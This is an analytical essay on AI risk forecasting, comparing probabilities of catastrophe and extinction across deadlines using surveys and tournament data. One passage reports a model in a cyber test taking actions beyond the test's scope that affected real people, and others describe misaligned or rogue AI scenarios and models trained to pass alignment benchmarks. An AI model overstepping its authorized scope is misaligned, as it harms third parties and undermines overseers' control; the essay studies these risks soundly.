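All four people take the same view of misuse, but it makes up a negligible share of the most worried person's estimate of the risk and nearly all of the sceptic's. A sceptic who answers 0.1% for both catastrophe and extinction therefore has more to explain than a worried person who answers 50% for both. The sceptic must both doubt that AI will be misaligned and think that people will hardly ever manage to do enormous harm with AI that obeys them.

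Misuse also lowers the horizon ratio, because the danger remains after people learn that AI is aligned. If the 3% builds up evenly over 75 years, the probability of catastrophe is about 10.8% within 25 years and 12.7% within 75, so the horizon ratio falls from 0.99 to 0.85.

The 3% is made up, but people who think about AI risk don't seem to regard misuse as negligible. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay written for a forecasting contest, includes a survey of 42 people, mostly from online communities interested in AI risk. Assuming that AGI exists and that aligned systems are at first much harder to build than misaligned ones, they gave an average probability of 62.5% that nobody would deliberately set AGI a task that would be catastrophic for humanity. That implies a 37.5% chance that somebody would, though many such attempts might fail.

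### Arguments for one dominant unknown

Equal answers require very high probabilities given M, and cautious people tend to avoid very high probabilities. Nate Soares thinks this caution can be a mistake. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he describes the *multi-stage fallacy*, in which someone splits an event into many steps, tries to look uncertain about each, and multiplies the probabilities. With n steps, this pushes the result towards 1 in 2ⁿ whatever the event is. Three steps at 50% each give 12.5%, and six give 1.6%.

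The error is in the later steps. Each probability should be conditional on the earlier steps having happened, which is strong evidence about what follows. Soares argues that if the future has matched the first couple of stages of a forecast, some underlying force probably connects all the stages, so the later ones should be close to certain. On the four questions, someone who gives 50% to catastrophe given misalignment, and another 50% to extinction given catastrophe, may be answering out of a habit of moderation. Their answers fall steeply, but they can be just as unreflective as equal ones.

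The survey in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* gives a rough idea of how large this effect is. Its respondents estimated six steps and also gave a direct estimate of the chance that out-of-control AGI causes a catastrophe, assuming AGI exists. Multiplying the average answers for the steps gives 18.7%, while the average direct estimate was 23.2%. Among the 14 people who called themselves experts, the figures were 29.6% and 39.1%. The products are lower, as Soares would predict, but nowhere near 1.6%. These respondents didn't retreat to 50% at every step, so the fallacy lowered their estimates by at most a fifth or a quarter. (They had also just seen the steps when they gave the direct estimate, which may have pulled the two numbers together.)

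Carlsmith, in replies printed alongside Soares's comments, agrees that the later steps may be correlated but doesn't accept that long chains are always misleading. For example, the chance that someone will be hit by lightning while a shark eats them, shortly after they win the lottery, is the product of several small numbers. If a hidden factor connects the steps of an argument, he says, the person making the argument should state that factor as a separate premise, give it a probability, and also count the cases where the event happens without it. This is the full formula above, where M is the factor and misuse is one way the event can happen without it.

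He also doubts that M, or any other single fact about the world, can play this role. To him, how hard alignment is, when advanced AI arrives and how well society responds seem largely unrelated, though a fact about who is right could connect them. He sketches an alternative argument with only two parts: AGI arrives by 2070, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleagues, who think it would then very probably kill everyone, are correct.

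This is probably the best defence of four equal answers available to someone who isn't an expert. Such a person may be unable to estimate hazards or escalation but think Yudkowsky has a 10% chance of being right about the whole picture, including that it happens before 2050. If he is right, all four outcomes occur. But for the answers to be equal, the person also has to believe that if Yudkowsky is wrong, AI poses almost no other danger. The defence is weakest here, because many of his critics expect serious trouble from AI but think people will survive it.

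### The chance that an argument is wrong

A different unknown could dominate a sceptic's answers. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the probability of some catastrophe at one in a billion. The report really gives the probability assuming that its own argument is sound. If A means that the argument is sound and X that the catastrophe happens:

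P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if the argument is flawed. The total probability is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. One in a thousand is a low estimate of the chance of a flaw. The paper cites research suggesting that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted.

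A sceptic may have an argument that current methods can't lead to dangerous AI. If the argument is right, each of the four disasters has at most a one in a million chance. If the sceptic thinks the argument has a 1% chance of being wrong, and would give each disaster a 10% chance in that case, all four answers come to about 0.1%. They are equal because each comes almost entirely from the sceptic's doubt about the same argument.

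But this doubt cancels out in the same way as P(M). The answers are equal only because the sceptic would give 10% to every outcome if the argument failed. If they would instead give 10% to catastrophe by 2100 and 3% to extinction by 2050, their answers should be 0.1% and 0.03%. A sceptic who has never considered what they would believe without the argument may use the same number for every outcome by default, but that doesn't justify equal answers.

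For worried people, the correction usually barely changes the total. Ord and colleagues note that it might turn 10% into 10.001%. It matters more for the very high probabilities that equal answers require, because doubt about an argument lowers a figure near 100% just as it raises one near zero. Suppose an argument convinces someone that a misaligned AI would have a 99% chance of killing everyone by 2050. If they allow a 20% chance that the argument is flawed, and would say 30% without it, the probability drops to about 85%. With P(M) at 10%, their answer for extinction by 2050 falls from 9.9% to 8.5%. A 20% chance of a serious flaw seems modest, because arguments about how superhuman AI would behave have been tested far less than the physics behind the paper's main example, the safety of particle colliders.

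### Partly misaligned AI

Current AI systems don't divide neatly into aligned and misaligned, although the belief in one decisive unknown also assumes that an AI is one or the other. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a test in which the UK AI Security Institute asked the company's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, it took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organizations. Those runs are a reason not to call the model aligned, but calling it misaligned hardly suggests that it would kill everyone if it could.

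Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) distinguishes three kinds of misalignment: misalignment the company knows about, unknown misalignment that depends on the context, and unknown misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour. The report rates catastrophic harm from the first two kinds as likely to be mitigated, but harm from the pervasive kind as only "somewhat likely" to be. If this is right, the probability of disaster given misalignment depends heavily on the kind of misalignment.

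The next table gives invented numbers for someone who thinks along these lines.

| | Probability | Catastrophe by 2100, if so | Extinction by 2100, if so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thoroughly misaligned | 5% | 98% | 96% |
| Partly misaligned | 15% | 20% | 4% |
| Aligned | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| **Overall** | | **7.9%** | **5.4%** |

This person gives misalignment of some kind a 20% chance, but neither overall figure is near 20%. The severity ratio is 0.68, although thorough misalignment alone would give 0.98. Counting only thorough misalignment as M doesn't change the ratio, because the partly misaligned systems then count as another route to disaster, like misuse, and lower it by the same amount.

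*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* is mixed evidence here. It divides possible worlds into low-risk and high-risk ones, and identifies whether alignment turns out to be easy as the best early way to tell them apart. But alignment is only one of several unknowns in its model, where a catastrophe requires six things to go wrong, so a low probability at any of the six steps is enough to make a world fairly safe.

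People's response is another. Carlsmith imagines a rogue AI that crashes the financial system and attacks everyone with biological weapons but kills only 50 million people. Governments then shut down the internet and destroy many computers to stop it. He thinks this could lead to worldwide research bans and even threats to bomb large computing centres. Soares agrees that it might, but he doesn't expect AI to stop at that level of damage. He generally expects people to waste warnings from AI. He predicted that even Covid, which he called a $10 trillion warning about pandemics, wouldn't end risky research on viruses.

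Fifty million deaths is well below a tenth of humanity, so Carlsmith's scenario wouldn't count as a catastrophe here. If the bans then worked, AI would have been misaligned and none of the four outcomes would have happened. All four answers would have to be lower than P(M), though they could still be close to each other.

Developers may also have to get alignment right repeatedly. Carlsmith expects them to deploy systems in limited settings, learn from what goes wrong and withdraw the ones that cause problems. He warns against picturing a single button that somebody presses with no idea what will happen. Suppose a new generation of AI arrives every five years, and each has an independent 0.7% chance of being misaligned and immediately causing a disaster. After 75 years and fifteen generations, the probability of disaster is 10%, the same as in the example with a single M. After 25 years it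 is 3.5%, so the horizon ratio is about 0.35 instead of 0.99.

Alignment in one generation of AI wouldn't be completely independent of alignment in the last, since developers would probably reuse methods that had worked, and an aligned AI might help align the next. But equal answers require nearly the opposite of independence: whether the first transformative AI is aligned would have to determine whether later ones are aligned for the rest of the century.

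### What 2026 evidence leaves open about misalignment

Tests of current models provide little evidence about P(M), even when the conclusion is reassuring. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm as of July 2026. They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the claim is true, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do such harm. They gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training, and found the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment.

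In the formula's terms, they thought P(disaster | M) was low for these models and left P(M) open. Transformative AI would be much more capable, so the main reason for reassurance would not apply to it.

Better tests could narrow the range, but Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. Two informed people could still put P(M) at 2% and 40%. If they agreed about everything else, and M were the only route to disaster, each of the second person's four answers would be twenty times the first person's, so the ratios among the four answers would be the same for both people.

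## Do real forecasts stay level when severity or deadline changes?

In most groups of forecasters, the typical forecast falls by half or more when the deadline moves from 2100 to 2050, and by three quarters or more when the outcome changes from catastrophe to extinction. In one large survey of AI researchers, adding a deadline left the median unchanged, which was reasonable given the researchers' own timelines.

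### Three dates and two severities

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is old for an AI forecasting study, but it covered all four outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022, and forecasting closed a month before ChatGPT came out. The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, about 30 of whom specialized in AI. Participants refined their forecasts in teams over four stages, and the organizers gave prizes for well-argued written reasons.

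The tournament used the 10% threshold for catastrophe and counted AI as causing extinction if it left fewer than 5,000 people alive. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports the medians below. The last column is the 2050 figure divided by the 2100 figure.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Horizon ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts: catastrophe | 0.35% | 5% | 12% | 0.42 |
| AI experts: extinction | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% | 0.37 |
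| **AI experts: severity ratio** | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.25 | |
| Superforecasters: catastrophe | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% | 0.34 |
| Superforecasters: extinction | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% | 0.08 |
| **Superforecasters: severity ratio** | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.18 | |

None of these ratios is close to 1. The AI experts' median for the broadest outcome, catastrophe by 2100, was 11 times their median for the narrowest, extinction by 2050. For the superforecasters, it was 71 times. Someone who answers 10% to both therefore disagrees with these groups about how much severity and deadline affect the probability, as well as about how dangerous AI is.

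The catastrophe forecasts for 2050 are close to what a constant annual risk would produce. If a 12% risk by 2100 built up at a constant rate from the end of 2022, the probability by 2050 would be 4.5%, and the AI experts' median was 5%. The same calculation for the superforecasters gives 0.77%, and their median was 0.73%. The forecasts for 2030 are much lower than a constant annual risk would imply (0.35% instead of 1.3% for the AI experts). Both groups seem to have expected a fairly safe decade followed by a lasting risk.

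The AI experts' severity ratio of 0.25 for 2100 is at the bottom of the range that Ryan Greenblatt's estimates allow for AI takeovers. Some tournament teams doubted that an AI would make the great effort needed to kill people in very remote places. Others replied that an AI could use engineered diseases or technologies that don't exist yet, and might need to succeed only once.

The superforecasters' severity ratio rises from 0.04 for 2050 to 0.18 for 2100. Between those dates, their probability of catastrophe rises by 1.40 percentage points and their probability of extinction by 0.35, a quarter as much. They may have expected later AI to be better at killing everyone, or they may have expected extinction to come many years after the catastrophe that led to it.

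Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to award a prize, so for dates after 2030 the organizers used reciprocal scoring. Forecasters predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and scored better the closer they came. The top-scoring fifth of each group gave lower and less level answers than the rest. Among those 16 superforecasters, the horizon ratio for catastrophe was 0.25 and the severity ratio for 2100 was 0.05. Among the top AI experts, the ratios were 0.17 and 0.08, though there were only five of them.

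This would count against level answers if good reciprocal scores correlated with good long-range forecasts. Hadshar reports some evidence that they correlate with accuracy over short periods, but nobody knows whether they do for forecasts out to 2100. The superforecasters also did better mainly at predicting one another, and they are a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts together.

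### Assuming that advanced AI arrives early

Long timelines could explain the tournament's low horizon ratios, even among forecasters who believe in a short transition window. Asking forecasters to assume that the AI has arrived helps show whether they believe in a short window.

The Forecasting Research Institute has come close to doing this. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the institute's monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists and members of the public. The ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, asked about an AI catastrophe with the same death toll as in the tournament. Forecasters answered for a slow scenario, in which AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid one, in which AI can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030.

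The Forecasting Research Institute gives these medians for the experts:

| Scenario | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Horizon ratio, 2050 to 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% | 0.5 |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% | 0.5 |

In the rapid scenario, half of the risk through 2100 comes after 2050, even though AI that matches the best humans exists twenty years before 2050. If nearly all the risk fell in the decade or so after that AI arrived, the figures for 2050 and 2100 would be nearly the same.

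The median forecasts imply a hazard of about 0.21% a year between 2031 and 2050 and 0.11% a year between 2051 and 2100. The hazard roughly halves, but it would have to fall to around 0.01% a year for a 10% forecast to stay nearly level for the rest of the century. The medians therefore don't support the idea that the risk is concentrated in a short window.

The horizon ratio is 0.5 in both the rapid and slow scenarios, which supports the same conclusion. A person who expects a short window should give a higher ratio in the rapid scenario, where the window is likely to be over by 2050, than in the slow one, where it may not have opened by then.

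Experts might also give a higher probability for 2100 than for 2050 because they think AI able to match the best humans will still be too weak to kill a tenth of humanity, and that the dangerous systems will come later. Or they might expect a misaligned AI to wait for decades, or people to keep misusing AI for as long as it exists. Some experts may have just doubled their 2050 figure because 2100 is much further away, which would involve as little calculation as giving the same figure for both dates.

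The tournament provides some evidence for a short window. In a follow-up survey, the institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arisen by 2070. It defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or AI that transforms the world comparably. A second version of the question assumed transformative AI, marked by a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15% over its previous peak.

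| | Extinction by 2100 | Extinction by 2200 | Horizon ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, assuming AGI by 2070 | 6% | 7% | 0.86 |
| AI experts, assuming transformative AI by 2070 | 3% | 5% | 0.60 |
| Superforecasters, with either assumption | 1% | 3% | 0.33 |

The AI experts' answers assuming AGI are the most nearly equal pair in the tournament. They imply that most of the danger comes within a few decades of AGI's arrival and that the following century adds only one percentage point. The superforecasters expected twice as much risk after 2100 as before it.

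However, only 23 AI experts answered, and their median probability by 2100 was twice as high for one definition as for the other, though the two describe similar worlds. The question also didn't specify that AI had to cause the extinction. If some of the later risk came from other sources, the horizon ratios for AI alone would be higher.

### Fifty deaths or 800 million

The panel's ninth wave also included a question about a much milder disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median probability of such an event by the end of 2050 was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public.

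In Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), experts put the probability of an AI catastrophe, without assuming either scenario, at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. Any catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity also kills 50 people, so the severity ratio for 2050 is 2/62, or 0.03.

The typical expert clearly distinguishes between the two events, whereas one who was expressing general alarm about AI as a percentage would have given similar numbers for both. But this is an easy test, because the death tolls differ by a factor of about 16 million.

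It is also weak evidence about whether catastrophes escalate to extinction, because forecasters most often expected the smaller events to come from cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

Forecasters gave different reasons why disasters would or wouldn't reach the 10% threshold. Some expected smaller disasters to serve as warnings, leading governments to impose protective rules before a larger one occurred. Such warnings would lower the probability of catastrophe relative to that of an event that kills 50 people, but they wouldn't necessarily lower the probability of extinction relative to that of catastrophe.

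### When adding a deadline leaves the median at 5%

The AI Impacts survey is the best-known case in which a median stayed level. In October 2023, AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues. It offered them $50 and told them only that the survey was about the future of AI progress. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that 2,778 responded, or 15%.

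Each respondent saw one of three questions, chosen at random. The broad question, about extinction or severe disempowerment, had a median answer of 5%. The question about loss of control had a median of 10%, although it was narrower. The third question added "within the next 100 years" to the broad one.

| Question | Respondents | Median | Mean | Share who gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
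| No deadline | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Through loss of control, no deadline | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |

The median was 5% with or without the deadline, a horizon ratio of 1. The respondents' own timelines make a ratio close to 1 reasonable, so the result isn't necessarily a sign of the neglect of time that ordinary forecasters showed about Assad.

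The survey also asked when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast was a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. This closely fits a simple curve in which the chance that such machines haven't yet arrived halves every 24 years. On that curve, the chance that they have arrived is 11% by 2027, 50% by 2047 and 94% by 2123. A respondent who accepts this curve and thinks the machines will have a 5% chance of causing extinction or disempowerment soon after they arrive should answer 5% with no deadline and 4.7% for the next 100 years. Most people would write 5% both times.

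The way the survey asked about timelines makes some difference, but not enough to change this conclusion. The 50% point was 34 years away for respondents who gave a probability for each of several years, and 17 years away for those who gave a year for each of several probabilities. Even with the later date, if the chance of no arrival halves every 34 years, the answer for the next century is still 4.3%.

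When the survey asked about full automation of all occupations instead of all tasks, the date given a 50% chance moved to 2116. A person who links the danger to that milestone should answer about 2.6% for the next 100 years and 5% with no deadline. The survey's researchers can't explain why the two timelines are so far apart, since a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job.

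So the equal medians fit both people who reasoned from the earlier timeline and people who ignored the deadline, and they barely help distinguish the two. To distinguish them, a survey would need to ask about a deadline, such as 2040, before which respondents expect only part of the danger.

Some respondents probably did take the deadline into account. The share who gave at least 10% was six percentage points lower with the deadline than without it. A gap that large would arise by chance between random groups of this size in only about one in a hundred surveys. The median stayed the same because it depends only on the middle answer.

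The same feature helps explain why the loss-of-control question had a higher median, although it describes a narrower event. If most people near the middle answer either 5% or 10%, the median is 10% when more than half of respondents give at least 10%, and 5% when fewer than half do. The share giving at least 10% was 51% for loss of control and 47% for the broader question. That four-point difference, which could easily be chance, doubled the median, while the six-point difference between 47% and 41% left it unchanged.

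Wording may also affect the answers. Adding the deadline and specifying loss of control both narrow the event, yet answers fell with the deadline and rose with the mention of losing control. That mention might bring to mind a cause that people hadn't considered, as the ending "-ing" brought words to mind in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment. If a phrase can move answers about as much as a deadline does, the exact size of the deadline's effect isn't very informative.

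All respondents also divided 100% among five long-run effects of human-level AI, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for extremely bad was again 5%, but the mean was only 9%. That category seems about as broad as extinction or severe disempowerment, and respondents had to assume that the AI will exist, so its mean should have been at least as high as the means for the other questions. It was probably lower because respondents had to give some of the 100% to good outcomes.

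The survey combined extinction with disempowerment, so it can't provide a severity ratio. AI Impacts says in its FAQ that it combined them because both would effectively be the end of humanity. It doesn't know how much of the 5% is for literal extinction, and some respondents' written comments mentioned other outcomes.

Some respondents did contradict themselves. When asked when AI would reach various milestones, about 200 of them, or 7%, gave at least one set of answers in which the probability was lower for a later year. The researchers discarded those answers. Some of these people had apparently misunderstood the format and made their probabilities for different years add up to 100%. The falling probabilities broke the extension rule, which level probabilities obey.

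AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but its FAQ lists the results as "coming soon", and the 2023 figures still appear to be the latest. In March 2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compared them with the answers of the audience at a Harvard event. Before the event, the median audience member chose the 40–60% band for extinction or severe disempowerment, which probably reflects who attends such events. Bands are a poor way to test whether two probabilities are equal, because 40% and 60% would look identical.

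### What the public expects in 10 and 50 years

The public's answers also change with the deadline. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 US adults and adjusted the results to represent the country. It estimated that 9% of adults thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 10 years, and that 22% thought this about the next 50 years. If everyone answered both versions, at least 13% of adults must have rated extinction as more likely over the longer period.

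These figures are shares of people, not probabilities, so dividing 9 by 22 doesn't give a horizon ratio. Suppose "moderately likely" means at least 30%. A person whose estimate rises from 29% to 31% would then be counted, but one whose estimate rises from 2% to 25% would not. The poll shows that many people respond to the deadline, but it doesn't show how strongly.

The Rethink Priorities survey is more useful for judging whether people who give such answers are simply expressing worry. An earlier YouGov poll had asked people how concerned they were that AI might end the human race. Rethink Priorities pointed out that respondents could take this as asking how likely extinction was, how bad it would be, or how anxious they felt. Its survey therefore asked about worry separately, and 72% of adults said they worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives. Worry was more closely associated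 with expecting AI to do net harm than with expecting extinction.

This is evidence against treating every stated probability of extinction as a measure of worry, since the two diverged in the answers. It doesn't rule out the influence of emotion, though. Someone who never worries about AI in daily life can still feel dread when reading a question about extinction and choose a number based on that feeling.

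The tournament's superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was nearly twice as likely as one from AI, at 4% compared with 2.13%. But when the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers among various risks, they gave the largest share to AI, so they evidently thought it deserved attention even without a high probability.

### How medians can hide individual answers

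All these results describe groups, but a flat answer comes from one person. The table shows two invented groups of five people and their probabilities of an AI catastrophe.

| | Group 1, by 2050 | Group 1, by 2100 | Group 2, by 2050 | Group 2, by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1% | 4% | | |
| Ben | 2% | 5% | | |
| Carl | 5% | 5% | | |
| Dina | 10% | 30% | | |
| Eve | 20% | 60% | | |
| Farid | | | 1% | 1% |
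| Grace | | | 1% | 1% |
| Hugo | | | 1% | 10% |
| Iris | | | 10% | 10% |
| Jonas | | | 10% | 10% |
| **Median** | **5%** | **5%** | **1%** | **10%** |

Group 1's median is 5% for both 2050 and 2100, although four of its five members gave a probability at least twice as high for 2100. In Group 2, only Hugo gave different probabilities for the two dates, but that was enough to raise the median tenfold.

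Medians can mislead only so much when the same people answer both questions. The median must rise if everyone's figure rises, so someone in Group 1 must have given equal answers. It can't change if no one's figure does, so someone in Group 2 must have given unequal ones. This limit disappears when different people answer each question, as in the AI Impacts survey. The two medians there could have come out the same even if every respondent would have given a lower figure for the next 100 years than for all time had they seen both questions.

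Medians are also a poor guide to the people whose answers are most likely to attract attention. In the AI Impacts survey, a minority of respondents gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%, more than three times the median of 5%. If each of them had given the same figure with and without a deadline, the median wouldn't have shown it. Nor would it have shown whether sceptics answered 0.1% to every question.

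Combining people who disagree strongly makes this worse. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the concerned group's median was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%. A median for everyone together could easily be a number that hardly any of them believed. That median might also change between two dates because a few people near the middle changed their forecasts, while both camps kept theirs.

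A better method is to calculate each person's ratio first and then take the median of those ratios. This gives 0.33 for Group 1 and 1 for Group 2, which describes both groups much better than the medians in the table do. The institute used this method in the panel's ninth wave to measure the share of total catastrophe risk that people attribute to AI. The median expert attributed 67% of the risk to AI in the rapid scenario and about 30% in the slow one.

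The same calculation would work for dates and severities in the tournament, where the same forecasters answered nearly every question. It would show how many of the 30 AI experts gave level answers, and whether those experts also had early timelines. The medians show only that level answers weren't typical of the group.

Forecasts by AI systems avoid some of these difficulties because one model can answer every version of a question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) is a dashboard of weekly catastrophe forecasts from several leading models, including how the risks would change if AI progressed faster or slower. The institute notes that models can cover many time horizons and severity thresholds without fatigue. Their forecasts could be a useful comparison for a person's answers, but they can't show why the person gave those answers.

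## Which further questions separate a reasoned equal answer from one driven by worry?

Asking people why they gave four equal answers may not reveal their reasoning, because anyone who has followed the debate about AI could cite a short transition window or near-certain extinction, even if neither influenced their answers. It is harder to make up further probabilities that fit the stated reason. Dread and beliefs about timing, escalation or misalignment can all produce four answers of 10%, but they lead to different answers when the questions change.

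### What each explanation predicts

Someone who expects a short window between 2030 and 2050 should give a far lower answer for 2030 than for 2050, and one close to zero for next month. An interviewer can also ask them to suppose that a worldwide ban delays the arrival of transformative AI until 2060. Their 2050 answers should then fall to almost nothing, while their 2100 answers should hardly change unless they think the delay would make AI safer.

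Believing that AI catastrophes escalate doesn't justify equal answers about pandemics or climate change, where Metaculus forecasters expect far less escalation. The belief also doesn't apply to small accidents. If an AI error shuts down a power grid and 50 people die, that doesn't make everyone else's death likely, so someone who holds the belief should still think such an accident far more probable than a catastrophe.

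Someone whose four answers depend on whether AI is misaligned should put all four near zero if told to assume it is aligned, and should rate all four high if told to assume it is misaligned. Evidence that halves their probability of misalignment should halve each answer, from 10% to 5%.

The interviewer needs the person's probability of catastrophe both if AI is misaligned and if it is aligned, because a single total may not show where the risk comes from. Suppose a person gives misalignment a 10% chance, and gives catastrophe a 30% chance if AI is misaligned and an 8% chance if it is aligned. The total is 3% plus 7.2%, or 10.2%, which is consistent with an overall answer of 10%. But most of that risk comes from aligned AI, so doubt about misalignment can't explain why this person's answers are equal.

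The wording of the assumption also matters. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, asked eight superforecasters how their probability of extinction from AI by 2100 would change if no aligned AGI existed by 2070. On average, they multiplied it by 0.8. The researchers suggest that some took the absence of aligned AGI as a sign that there was no AGI at all. Six experts who were worried about AI multiplied theirs by 1.5. An interviewer should therefore state that transformative AI has arrived and say whether it is aligned.

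If worry produced the 10%, the person should give a similar number for other questions that cause the same worry, even when the deadline is next year or the accident is small. A generally anxious person might also give 10% for pandemics and asteroids. Someone who dreads only AI would not, so varied answers about other hazards don't rule out dread of AI.

The table lists what each explanation implies. A dash means that it implies nothing definite by itself.

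| Question or assumption | Short window | Escalation | Misalignment decides | Feeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | Far less likely than by 2050 | – | – | About as likely as by 2050 |
| Transformative AI arrives only in 2060 | 2050 answers near zero, 2100 answers similar | – | 2050 answers near zero | Little change |
| AI accident that kills 50 people | – | Far more likely than a catastrophe | – | About as likely as a catastrophe |
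| Extinction after a pandemic or climate catastrophe | – | Far less likely than after an AI catastrophe | – | About as likely, if the anxiety is general |
| Transformative AI is aligned | – | – | All four answers near zero | Little change |
| Transformative AI is misaligned | – | – | All four answers rise together | Little change, or a rise out of fright |
| Misalignment becomes half as likely | – | – | All four answers halve | Little change |
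| Dread grows without new evidence | No change | No change | No change | Answers rise |

Since four equal answers usually require both a short window and a high escalation probability, the person's further answers should fit both columns.

Most of the last column would also fit someone who feels little dread but ignores the question's details, as many forecasters seem to have done with Assad. Only the last row separates dread from inattention. It has to refer to a change in dread, because a calm person who works out a 10% chance of extinction then has good reason to dread it. Dread could therefore be either a cause or a result of high answers.

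A sceptic who answers out of irritation would keep giving 0.1% even when told to assume that AI is superhuman, misaligned and already in use. But at least one sceptical superforecaster in *Conditional Trees*, who gave extinction from AI a 0.1% chance, raised that to 10% on the assumption that by 2030 AI systems would be keeping large numbers of people from their money, from voting or from moving freely. They gave this scenario a 0.5% chance of happening. Since 10% of 0.5% is 0.05%, it accounted for half of their original 0.1%.

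### Rebuilding two people's answers

The *reconstruction test* compares a person's stated probabilities with those implied by their other beliefs. The interviewer asks how likely transformative AI is to arrive by each deadline, how likely it is to cause a catastrophe if it arrives, and how likely a catastrophe is to end in extinction. For each deadline, multiplying the first two answers gives the implied probability of catastrophe, and multiplying all three gives the implied probability of extinction.

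Suppose two people, A and B, both answer 10% to all four headline questions. The first four rows show their other beliefs, and the last four show what those beliefs imply.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI arrives by 2050 | 90% | 40% |
| Transformative AI arrives by 2100 | 95% | 80% |
| It causes a catastrophe, if it arrives | 11% | 12.5% |
| The catastrophe ends in extinction | 95% | 30% |
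| **Rebuilt: catastrophe by 2050** | **9.9%** | **5%** |
| **Rebuilt: catastrophe by 2100** | **10.5%** | **10%** |
| **Rebuilt: extinction by 2050** | **9.4%** | **1.5%** |
| **Rebuilt: extinction by 2100** | **9.9%** | **3%** |

The figures rebuilt from A's other beliefs are all within 0.6 percentage points of 10%, so those beliefs account for A's equal answers. B's other beliefs account for only one of B's four answers, the one for catastrophe by 2100. For extinction by 2050, they imply a probability less than a sixth of the one B gave.

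These calculations assume that any disaster follows soon after arrival, that early and late AI are equally dangerous, and that weaker AI can't cause a catastrophe. If B accepts those assumptions, B can't keep both sets of numbers.

B could drop the assumption about early and late AI. To keep all four answers at 10% without changing the arrival dates, B would then have to think that AI arriving before 2050 has a 25% chance of causing a catastrophe, that AI arriving later has no chance of causing one, and that every catastrophe ends in extinction. The interviewer can ask whether B believes all three claims.

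B might also reply that weaker AI could help someone design a pandemic. This is a reasonable objection to the calculations, but it doesn't justify the equal answers. If weaker AI adds five percentage points to the probability of catastrophe by 2050, it also adds about five to the probability by 2100, raising it to roughly 15%. And to raise the probability of extinction by 2050 to 10%, weaker AI would have to add 8.5 points, although B thinks most catastrophes leave survivors.

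B may have read the four questions as four wordings of one question, "Will AI go terribly wrong?", and answered it calmly, so the mismatch doesn't show that worry produced B's answers. It also doesn't show that B exaggerates the danger, because B's other beliefs still imply a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2100, almost the same as A's figure.

It doesn't make A the better forecaster either. Although A's numbers fit together and B's don't, B's arrival figures match the median expert's in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, while A's figure for 2050 is more than twice as high.

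The mismatch also doesn't show which of B's numbers should change. B could mechanically adjust all of them by the smallest amount that makes them consistent. Yuan and colleagues tried this on AI systems' forecasts and improved the Brier score by 2.8%, less than a third of the gain from their model that read the reasons. B, too, would probably do better to reconsider the reasons than to adjust the numbers mechanically.

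A question about 2030 tests A's answers further. Suppose A gives transformative AI a 30% chance of arriving by then. A's beliefs then imply a 3.3% chance of catastrophe by 2030 (0.30 × 11%) and a 3.1% chance of extinction. If A answers about 3%, the answers are steep before the window and flat after it, as a short window requires. If A answers 10% again, that fits A's other beliefs only if AI has about a 91% chance of arriving by 2030, three times what A said. In that case, A's first four answers matched the figures rebuilt from A's beliefs but were not derived from them.

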